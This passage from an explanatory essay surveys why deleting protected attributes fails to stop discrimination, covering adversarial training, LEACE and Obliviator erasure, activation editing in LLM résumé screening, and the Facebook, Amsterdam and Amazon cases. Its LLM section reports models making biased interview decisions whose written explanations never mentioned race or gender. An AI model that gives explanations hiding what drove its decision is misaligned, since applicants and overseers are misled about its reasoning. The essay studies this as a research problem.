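Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar effect in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. The policies were meant to help people with convictions, but racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly after they took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see criminal records. The employers were people, not models, so this is evidence about the incentive to rely on race when other information is removed, more than about the effects of retraining a model.

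The paper also proves that for every simplified rule, some more complex rule is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group. This result is of limited use to the lender because the better rule may have to use both the deleted feature and group membership. In the example, it would rank disadvantaged applicants with both qualifications first.

Deletion can sometimes help the disadvantaged group without contradicting the theorem. If the groups are equal in size and the decision-maker admits 37% of applicants, the most accurate rule admits exactly those with both qualifications. Fewer than 3% of those admitted are from the disadvantaged group. A rule based on the first qualification alone raises that share to 10%, but about a quarter of the people it admits will fail.

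### Screening sets of features instead

With many features, it is impractical to screen every set of features as well as each single one, because there are too many sets. 100 features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. In total there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 sets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a million sets a second would take roughly three million times the age of the universe to check them all.

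Checking only small sets of features would be quicker but would not support a guarantee. Suppose the data record ten fair coin flips for each applicant, and an applicant belongs to group A if the number of heads is even. Someone who knows all ten flips can work out the applicant's group, but someone who knows only nine can do no better than guess. Checking many sets also produces false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 1% of harmless sets, a lender that tests 4,950 harmless pairs would have to investigate about 50 of them.

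For linear regression, Yeom and colleagues' search avoids the counting problem because the components it covers include every subset of the model's terms. The search took less than a second on their data. However, it detects only straight-line associations, so it would miss the points system based on postcode and type of home, which has a parity gap of 0.40 although neither part of the score correlates with group.

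For other models, the lender can skip the subsets and train one strong predictor of group on all the remaining features, as Feldman and colleagues proposed. The full set reveals at least as much about group as any subset, because a predictor does not have to use every feature. If the predictor reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on a large sample of new applicants, then some lending model could have a parity gap of about 0.68, even if every feature passed its own test.

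Low accuracy proves much less, because a better predictor might have succeeded. A logistic regression trained on the two coins would give both a weight of zero and do no better than chance. A decision tree that chooses each question for its immediate benefit would gain nothing by asking about either coin first. A more flexible method could easily learn the two-coin rule, but rules that involve more coins require far more data. Ten coins have 1,024 possible combinations, so 10,000 records would contain only about ten examples of each. Thirty coins have more than a billion, and almost every new applicant would have a combination absent from the training data.

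The lender also cannot tell from a high accuracy which features to delete. It could delete each feature in turn and see whether the predictor gets worse, but this test misses duplicates. If two columns both record the applicant's postcode, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look harmless. More carefully, the lender could delete the feature whose removal lowers the predictor's accuracy most, retrain the predictor on the rest, and repeat. With 100 features, this could require training up to 5,050 predictors, and the lender might still delete more features than necessary. In the example with 100 equally weak proxies, a lender that wanted a limit below 0.1 would have to delete all but one feature.

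## Removing an attribute from images, text and embeddings

Suppose the lender also asks each applicant for a short letter explaining why they want the loan, and has a model read it. The letter has no group column to delete. The lender can remove names and pronouns, but vocabulary, spelling and grammar also differ between groups. Removing group information from an image is even harder, because an image is a grid of brightness values and no single pixel has a meaning on its own.

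### What images and text reveal

In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and reached an AUC of between 0.91 and 0.99. Factors that could have explained this result, such as body-mass index or differences in disease, predicted race only weakly. The networks could still predict race when the researchers blurred the images, or filtered them until a person could hardly tell that they were X-rays. A hospital that wanted to remove race from such images would not know which part to delete. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that found demographic attributes in the outputs of several large models for medical images.

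Short texts also reveal a good deal about their writers. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict the writer's gender, age (under or over 35) and race, with each group making up half of the data. The networks were right about gender 67.7% of the time, age 64.8% and race 83.9%. The figure for race is probably too high for ordinary text, because an earlier project had inferred the race labels partly from the words in the tweets.

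A model can also learn an attribute that nobody trained it to find. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network only to tell happy tweets from sad ones, then trained a second model to predict race from the first network's internal numbers. The second model was right 64.5% of the time, even though both races had the same share of happy tweets, so race did not help with the original task. When they skewed the data so that 80% of the happy tweets came from one race and 80% of the sad tweets from the other, its accuracy rose to 73.5%.

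Dialect can affect a model's judgements as well as its internal representations. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the people who wrote them. The models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive without removing this prejudice. A lender's model could give a letter a lower score because of its dialect, even after the lender had removed every name.

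The internal numbers in these experiments form an embedding, the list of numbers into which a model turns an image, a text or a record. Many of the embeddings in this section have 768 numbers. An attribute can be spread thinly across all the numbers in an embedding, like the 100 weak proxies in the lender's data, so deleting individual numbers as if they were columns may not remove it. Concept erasure therefore alters the whole embedding so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from it. An organisation can do this once before passing the embeddings on.

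### Training against an adversary

One way to do this is to build the removal into training. Elazar and Goldberg tested a common version, which has three parts:

1. An encoder turns each text into an embedding.
2. A classifier uses the embedding to predict the task label, such as sentiment.
3. An adversary uses the same embedding to predict the protected attribute.

Training improves the adversary's predictions as far as it can. At the same time it adjusts the encoder and the classifier to minimise

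> task loss − λ × adversary's loss,

where a loss measures how bad a set of predictions is, and λ sets how much weight to give to hiding the attribute. If all goes well, the adversary ends up guessing at random.

After 50 rounds of training on sentiment, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with the same design on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. A new predictor beat the adversary for every combination of task and attribute they tried. In the table, "mentions" is the task of predicting whether a tweet mentions another user.

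| Task and attribute | Fresh predictor, ordinary training | Fresh predictor, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the newly trained predictor of race was even more accurate, at 59.7%. The groups were equal in size, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Someone could therefore build a model on these embeddings with a parity gap of at least 2 × 0.597 − 1 = 0.19, even though a developer who looked only at the adversary's score would have expected no gap.

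The difference probably arises because the encoder is trained only against the current adversary. It can succeed by changing how it encodes race faster than the adversary can adapt, whereas a predictor trained afterwards learns from a fixed encoding. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the information, and with λ above 5 the network stopped learning its main task. They advise against relying on adversarial training for fairness.

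Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same problem in a network that predicts a mouse's age from the activity of its genes. During training, an adversary tries to recover the mouse's sex, the tissue type and the source of the data. To make the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two updates that hid the attributes from it. A plain logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about these attributes. Giving the adversary more weight usually reduced this information, though not steadily. The study did not repeat the experiment on tweets, but it suggests that the weakness is not limited to text or older networks.

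### Erasing what a linear predictor can read

A second approach leaves the encoder alone and applies a formula to its finished embeddings. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give one that provably stops every linear predictor from reading the attribute, while changing the embeddings as little as possible. The name stands for "least-squares concept erasure", and the formula is

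> r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here x is a person's embedding and μ is the average embedding. The matrix W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x.

With two groups, the formula simplifies to

> r(x) = x − s(x) × d, where s(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

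The vector d is group B's average embedding minus group A's, and Σ describes how the numbers in the embedding vary together. The score s(x) measures how far a person's embedding leans towards group B. Its average is exactly 1 higher in group B than in group A, so on average the formula subtracts one more d from group B's embeddings than from group A's, which makes the two groups' average embeddings equal.

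Suppose the lender's model turns each letter into two uncorrelated numbers, each with a variance of 1. Group A's average is (−0.3, −0.4) and group B's is (0.3, 0.4), so d is (0.6, 0.8). An applicant with the embedding (1, 0.5) has a score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The erased embedding is (1 − 0.6, 0.5 − 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3). After erasure, both groups average (0, 0).

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness, the property that no linear predictor can predict the attribute from an embedding better than a constant guess, holds exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. A linear predictor's average output for a group is its output for that group's average embedding, so groups with the same average embedding also get the same average output. The proof covers convex losses, which include the usual measures of error in training. With these losses, varying the predictions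 within a group gives an average loss at least as high as giving everyone in the group the average prediction. Since that average is the same for every group, a linear predictor can do no better than giving everyone the same answer.

The guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the formula. On new people, the group averages will differ slightly, and the error grows with the length of the embedding relative to the number of records. The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. Suppose an embedding is a single number, which is 0 for everyone in group A and either −1 or 1 with equal probability for everyone in group B. Both groups average 0, so the attribute is linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But the square of the number is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, so a model that can compute squares can identify everyone's group.

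Even a linear score can produce a large parity gap here once the lender adds a cut-off. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it approves half of group B and nobody in group A. Belrose and colleagues list "statistical parity" for linear classifiers among the consequences of linear guardedness, but this means equal average scores, which do not guarantee equal approval rates.

"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. BERT, a language model released in 2018, turned the biographies into embeddings, and a classifier predicted each person's profession. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. The gap in this table measures how much the classifier's accuracy within each profession differed between men and women.

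| | Accuracy on profession | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Erased embeddings | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Erased embeddings, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier to the erased embeddings undid about two-thirds of the improvement. Any organisation that receives cleaned embeddings will refit its classifier, so the last row applies to a lender that buys them. The gap in the table is in correct identifications within each profession, and linear guardedness does not control that gap.

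### Aiming at full independence

If an attribute were completely removed, the embedding would be statistically independent of it, and no predictor could use the embedding to guess the attribute better than chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) try to achieve this in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, using a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. LEACE deals with correlations between the attribute and the embedding's own numbers, while this criterion also considers smooth functions of those numbers. In the example with 0 and ±1, it would detect the link between group and the square. If the family of functions is rich enough, the criterion is zero only when the embedding and the attribute are independent.

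No formula gives the best erasure under this criterion, so Obliviator works in rounds. In each round, it trains a small network whose output depends less on the attribute but still depends on the original embedding and, if available, the task label. It then rearranges this output to bring out useful information that has no measured link with the attribute, and uses the result in the next round. On three data sets with embeddings tuned for the task, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of predicting the attribute to close to chance, while the best earlier method left it 12 to 14 percentage points above chance.

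How much removing an attribute reduces performance on the task depends heavily on how closely the two are linked. Akbari and colleagues showed this with tweets labelled by sentiment and race, removing information about race until the best predictor of race was down to 55% accuracy.

| Makeup of the happy tweets, by race | Sentiment accuracy, before / after | Parity gap, before / after |
|---|---|---|
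| 50% / 50% | 75.4% / 74.5% | 0.108 / 0.024 |
| 60% / 40% | 75.6% / 69.6% | 0.227 / 0.060 |
| 70% / 30% | 74.2% / 62.8% | 0.311 / 0.065 |
| 80% / 20% | 72.4% / 57.8% | 0.375 / 0.067 |

The sad tweets had the opposite makeup. With balanced data, erasure lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the most skewed data, it lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points, leaving the model not much better than chance. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a distorted picture of how race and language are related. In such data, sentiment and race are correlated, so removing information about one tends to remove information about the other. Better embeddings can reduce the loss of accuracy. Using embeddings from DeepSeek, a larger language model, the researchers removed gender from the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession, provided that the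 method could use the profession labels.

Obliviator aims to make the embeddings independent of the attribute, but the researchers can only estimate independence from a sample. They check the result by trying to predict the attribute, using the best of ten attempts, three with neural networks and seven with support vector machines, another type of classifier. In one of their tests, which used a simpler, single-step version of the erasure, the neural networks did no better than chance at predicting gender, but a support vector machine reached about 80%. A developer who had tried only neural networks would have wrongly concluded that the embeddings no longer revealed gender. Failed attempts at prediction therefore cannot certify a limit that holds for every predictor.

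### When the task and the attribute are linked

He and colleagues prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. If the task label and the attribute are associated, and a linear model can still predict the task from the embedding, then a linear model can also predict the attribute in the whole population, among people with the same task label, or both.

In the earlier example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay. If, in both groups, a linear score averages 1 for people who repay and 0 for people who default, its overall average is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. This difference comes entirely from the repayment rates, but it still means that group is not linearly guarded. To make the averages equal, erasure has to change the scores differently in the two groups, for example by lowering group A's by 0.1 and raising group B's by 0.1.

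| Average score | Repayers, A / B | Defaulters, A / B | Everyone, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| After erasure | 0.9 / 1.1 | −0.1 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The overall difference is gone, but the score now differs between group A and group B borrowers who both repaid. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, meaning that the embedding reveals something about the attribute to a person who already knows the task label. Stretching the scores in one group instead of shifting them would not avoid it, and neither would a stronger method that made the embedding completely independent of group. If such an embedding still carries information about repayment, it must reveal something about group among people with the same repayment record. This is a version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds.

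He and colleagues are mainly concerned with privacy. They consider a hospital that shares embeddings of its images for one purpose and wants to reveal nothing else. Their test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had invasive treatment. A pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one.

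After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube from the embeddings among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. Two common checks nevertheless suggested that the embeddings were safe. A linear predictor of the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the theory requires. The best attack on new images reached an AUC of 0.804, less than the 0.886 that someone could get from the diagnosis alone.

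He and colleagues also tested their own variant, task-conditional LEACE, which equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis group. All figures in this table are AUCs.

| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting a pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
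| Detecting a pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE made the linear model much worse at its task, and it affected patients unevenly. Before erasure, the model detected a pneumothorax more reliably in patients with a tube than in those without one. Afterwards, it detected one less reliably in patients with a tube. If the attribute had been race, the erasure would have created a new difference in error rates between the groups. The new variant avoided most of the damage, but by design it keeps the overall link between tube and diagnosis, so a lender that had promised a small parity gap could not use it to keep that promise.

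An alternative method, proposed earlier for medical embeddings, uses regression to predict each embedding from the protected attribute, then subtracts the prediction. When He and colleagues applied it to these X-rays, a neural network became better at detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original embeddings, depending on the model that produced them.

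To test how far the results generalise, the researchers took 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was to be hidden. They used embeddings from four image models. After LEACE, linear predictors without the task label did little better than chance on new photographs, with average AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554. The best attackers given the task label averaged 0.860 to 0.900, keeping more than nine-tenths of their original advantage over chance. Most of the information they could recover was nonlinear, which LEACE is not meant to remove.

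These attributes are only stand-ins for sensitive ones, and in most pairs the two attributes were weakly associated. The new variant helped linear models mainly on the strongly associated pairs, and its benefit across all 85 pairs did not pass the researchers' preset statistical test. The X-ray evidence is more realistic, but it comes from one pair of labels, and few patients had a tube without a pneumothorax.

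### Networks trained for equal outcomes

A developer may leave the embeddings unchanged and train the network to approve both groups at the same rate. This can make the attribute easier to recover from the network. The lender's equal-approval model has to accept some people in group B who are less likely to repay than people it refuses in group A. A network can do this only if it can at least roughly distinguish the groups.

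Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested this on the CelebA photographs. They trained networks on all 72 ordered pairs of nine attributes, with one attribute as the task and the other as the protected one. For each pair, they used 12 strengths of a penalty on the demographic parity gap. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 cases, the classifier tended to become more accurate as the penalty increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether a person was labelled "attractive", a stronger penalty raised the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

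To find out how the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, one for the task and one for the protected attribute. Adding a multiple of the second output to the first raises one group's scores relative to the other's, which closes the parity gap. On some tasks, the decisions of this model, which explicitly uses group membership, closely matched those of networks trained with the penalty. The researchers could also identify people who would have received a favourable decision if they had appeared to be of the other gender. They conclude that the penalised networks exhibit disparate treatment, even though these networks do not receive the protected attribute as an input.

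A small parity gap is therefore not evidence that a network no longer encodes the protected attribute. The researchers found the same effect when they altered the training labels to equalise outcomes instead of adding a penalty. They do not expect this effect from methods that try to remove the attribute from the last layer, such as adversarial training, though earlier layers might still encode the attribute.

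### Race and gender inside a language model

Large language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they produce a set of internal numbers (activations) for every word or part of a word at every layer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied models that screen job applicants. They took real résumés from the information technology sector and changed the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or white and male or female. They asked each model whether to offer an interview and compared the interview rates. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

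With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the differences were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the difference rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These differences disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for résumés where changing the name had changed the decision.

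Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

The researchers' remedy was to edit the activations while the model was running:

1. They ran the model on a separate set of artificial prompts that differed in race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer.
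2. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u for race and another for gender.
3. They found the midpoint b between the two groups along each direction.
4. When the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint, at every layer and every word.

For a single direction of length 1, the edit is

> v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the activation's position along the direction. Everyone ends up at the same position, halfway between the groups. Simply setting the position to zero stopped some of the models from giving usable answers.

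Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open models. It reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below one. The edit also worked on the résumés with college names, although the researchers had found the directions using prompts that stated or signalled race in other ways. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, by 0.5 points or less for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. Earlier edits by Nguyen and Tan (2025) had removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and did not transfer well between prompt styles.

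This is the most encouraging result for erasure in a realistic task, but it does not show that the edit removed all information about the candidate's race from the model. The edit has no proof like LEACE's, and the researchers aimed to even out decisions, not to erase every trace of race and gender. They also compared résumés that were identical apart from the name or college. Real groups of applicants differ in many other ways, so a model could pass this test and still have a large parity gap.

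The tests covered only two races and two genders, and left out age, disability and pregnancy. The prompts typically had no detailed job description, even though adding ordinary details had exposed the bias. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in the three commercial models but could not apply the method to them. An employer that rents such a model could not apply it either.

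## Feature removal in deployed systems and in law

Organisations that remove features from a deployed system seldom publish the model or its results, so outsiders can rarely measure the effect. The best evidence comes from an advertising tool that Facebook changed to settle a lawsuit.

### Facebook's audience tool

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people and found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. An employer could, for example, upload a list of its staff and advertise jobs to similar people. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing ads from protected groups. The parties settled a year later, and Facebook built a second version of the tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and employment ads. The new version did not use age, gender, relationship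 status, religious views, school, political views, zip code, or whom users said they were interested in.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions. They drew source audiences of 10,000 people from public voter records, which include each voter's gender and age. They gave each source audience to both versions, targeted the same ad at the two resulting audiences, and used Facebook's statistics to see who received it.

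| Source audience | Original tool | Tool without demographic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| All men | Over 99% men | Over 95% men |

Switching from an all-female to an all-male source audience raised the share of men who received the ad by about 95 percentage points with the original tool and about 86 points with the new one. Removing eight inputs therefore reduced the difference by only about a tenth.

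The results for age were similar. When everyone in the source audience was between 18 and 24, the people who received the ad averaged about 22 years old with either tool. When everyone was 65 or over, the averages were between 57 and 63.

Race was harder to measure because Facebook does not report it. The researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to make separate lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters. They asked Facebook how many users an ad could reach in each audience, with and without the people on one of these lists. The drop in the estimate showed roughly what share of the list was in the audience.

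| Source audience | Tool | Share of Black list included | Share of white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| All Black | Without demographic inputs | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| All white | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| All white | Without demographic inputs | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, the new tool did no better than the original. When the source audience was Black, the original tool was 3.8 times as likely to include a Black voter from the voter lists as a white one, and the new tool was 5.1 times as likely. Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 source lists for each race and found slightly less skew with the new tool than with the original. They call the results for race suggestive rather than conclusive because most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists.

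They also tried the tool as an employer might, using Facebook employees as the source audience. When they ran a job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience based on random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second.

Even a balanced audience would not have ensured balanced results, because Facebook uses a separate system to decide which members of an audience see an ad. Removing inputs from the system that builds the audience had no effect on this separate system. When the researchers targeted different job ads at the same audience, 72% of the people who saw the ad for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men.

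Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The tool's list of inputs could have passed inspection while its audiences remained almost as skewed as before. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed in a settlement with the US Justice Department to retire the tool. It later built a system that corrects the delivery of ads instead.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

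Amsterdam chose its features more carefully and was unusually open about the results. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes unannounced, so wrongly flagging someone can harm them. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The finished model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

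The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the cases it flagged. These figures for the original model come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom:

| | Dutch citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
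| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-citizens fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch citizens fared worse on the last, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch citizens were mistakes. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, even though nationality was not one of the model's inputs.

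The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-citizens. So the model was probably not just copying the caseworkers' current habits.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among people whose applications had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and the label. To do it, the developers needed to know each person's nationality, which they had withheld from the model.

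After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were mistakes grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap also widened. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people than the city had intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000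 on it, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the extra flags probably came from a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of all applicants, a difference of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in ten. Whatever the cause, the fairness the city measured on the earlier applications did not carry over to the new ones.

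The Amsterdam case also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check such a model, even with the developer's help. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned the totals. It could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry does not give the pilot's results.

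### Amazon's recruiting tool

In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The developers had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two all-women's colleges.

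The developers edited the tool to make it neutral to those terms. According to Reuters, this did not rule out the tool finding other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. For instance, it favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. A reviewer listing proxies for gender would be unlikely to include either verb.

Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters did not report how large the tool's bias was before or after the edits, so the case illustrates the problem of unlisted proxies but does not show how much the edits helped.

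### What these cases cannot show

These cases cannot show how often feature removal fails, because they are not a fair sample of the organisations that have tried it. Lawsuits and investigations usually follow complaints, and researchers learn more from a surprising failure than from an uneventful success. A lender whose model became much fairer after it removed a feature would have little reason to tell anyone.

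Only the Facebook study compared similar systems with and without the removed features. Amsterdam never published results for a version of Smart Check that used nationality and gender, and such a version might have been worse. Höltgen and Oliver's experiments compared models with and without the protected attribute, so they are better evidence of the typical benefit of removing it.

The cases are still relevant to a guarantee because a single counterexample disproves the claim that feature removal always prevents discrimination. Facebook's tool is a well-measured counterexample, and Amsterdam's model is a second one on the measure the city chose.

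### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

Some legal tests apply to a model's inputs and others to its results. Feature removal is most relevant to disparate treatment, which concerns the reasons for a decision. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that most scholars have assumed that, under American law, leaving protected attributes out of a model is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone deliberately chose other features to disadvantage a group. The paper argues that European law is stricter.

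Direct discrimination in EU law does not require intent, and an organisation generally cannot defend it by showing that it had a good reason. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the use of gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps to predict claims. Indirect discrimination, however, can be lawful if the organisation has a proportionate justification. Whether a lender can justify using a proxy therefore depends largely on whether its use counts as direct or indirect discrimination.

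Weerts and colleagues propose two conditions for treating a model's use of a proxy as direct discrimination:

1. **Proxy capacity.** The criterion is "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute.
2. **Proxy use.** The model applies the criterion in a way that leads to less favourable treatment. The criterion need not be the main cause, but it must have a significant influence.

The classic British case on the first condition concerned a swimming pool that gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man therefore had to pay, while a woman of the same age got in free. The policy did not mention sex, but the difference in retirement ages disadvantaged only men. British courts call this "exact correspondence", which means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute, although the criterion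 need not disadvantage everyone who has it.

The Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. In a 2021 case, it said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous political, philosophical or religious signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban does not correspond exactly to religion, since it would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

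Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts look for a deterministic rather than a statistical link between a criterion and a protected attribute. Judges often ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person "but for" that attribute. The man of 61, for example, would have reached retirement age but for his sex.

The lender's postcode rule would probably not meet this standard, because refusing everyone in South disadvantages 1,000 group A borrowers as well as 4,000 from group B. The correspondence would be inexact under the British test even if 99% of people in South belonged to group B. A rejected applicant would have a better chance with a claim of indirect discrimination, and the lender could then try to justify the rule.

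A feature can also be a strong statistical proxy without meeting the legal test. In the Adult income records, all 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian-Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this as an inextricable link, partly because the group is so small and partly because the Court of Justice has held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. They are much more confident that a court would accept the link for the value "husband", which applies to 19,715 men and one woman in the same records. Sharma's statistical test flagged both "husband" and several countries of birth.

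Joint proxies, which combine several features, can qualify too. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attending the school nor being over a certain age reveals a person's sex, but everyone who meets both conditions is a man. Courts have not yet settled how complicated such a combination can be and still qualify.

To test the second condition, an investigator can change the proxy in an applicant's record and see whether the decision changes. This is easy when the proxy is a single column and the investigator can query the model, but much harder with a photograph, because no one knows which pixel values to change to alter only a person's apparent skin colour. Even if the decision changes, that may not be enough. An employee dismissed by a women's gym for stealing from the changing room could say that she would not have had access to the room if she were not a woman,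 but she was dismissed because of the theft.

Weerts and colleagues warn that a model can pass both tests and still discriminate directly. Courts have applied the idea of an inextricable link inconsistently, and they recognise other forms of direct discrimination, such as decisions influenced by a person's unconscious bias. Weerts and colleagues intend the framework to help claimants and developers find warning signs, and they list its misuse as "a certification of nondiscrimination" among the possible harms of publishing it.

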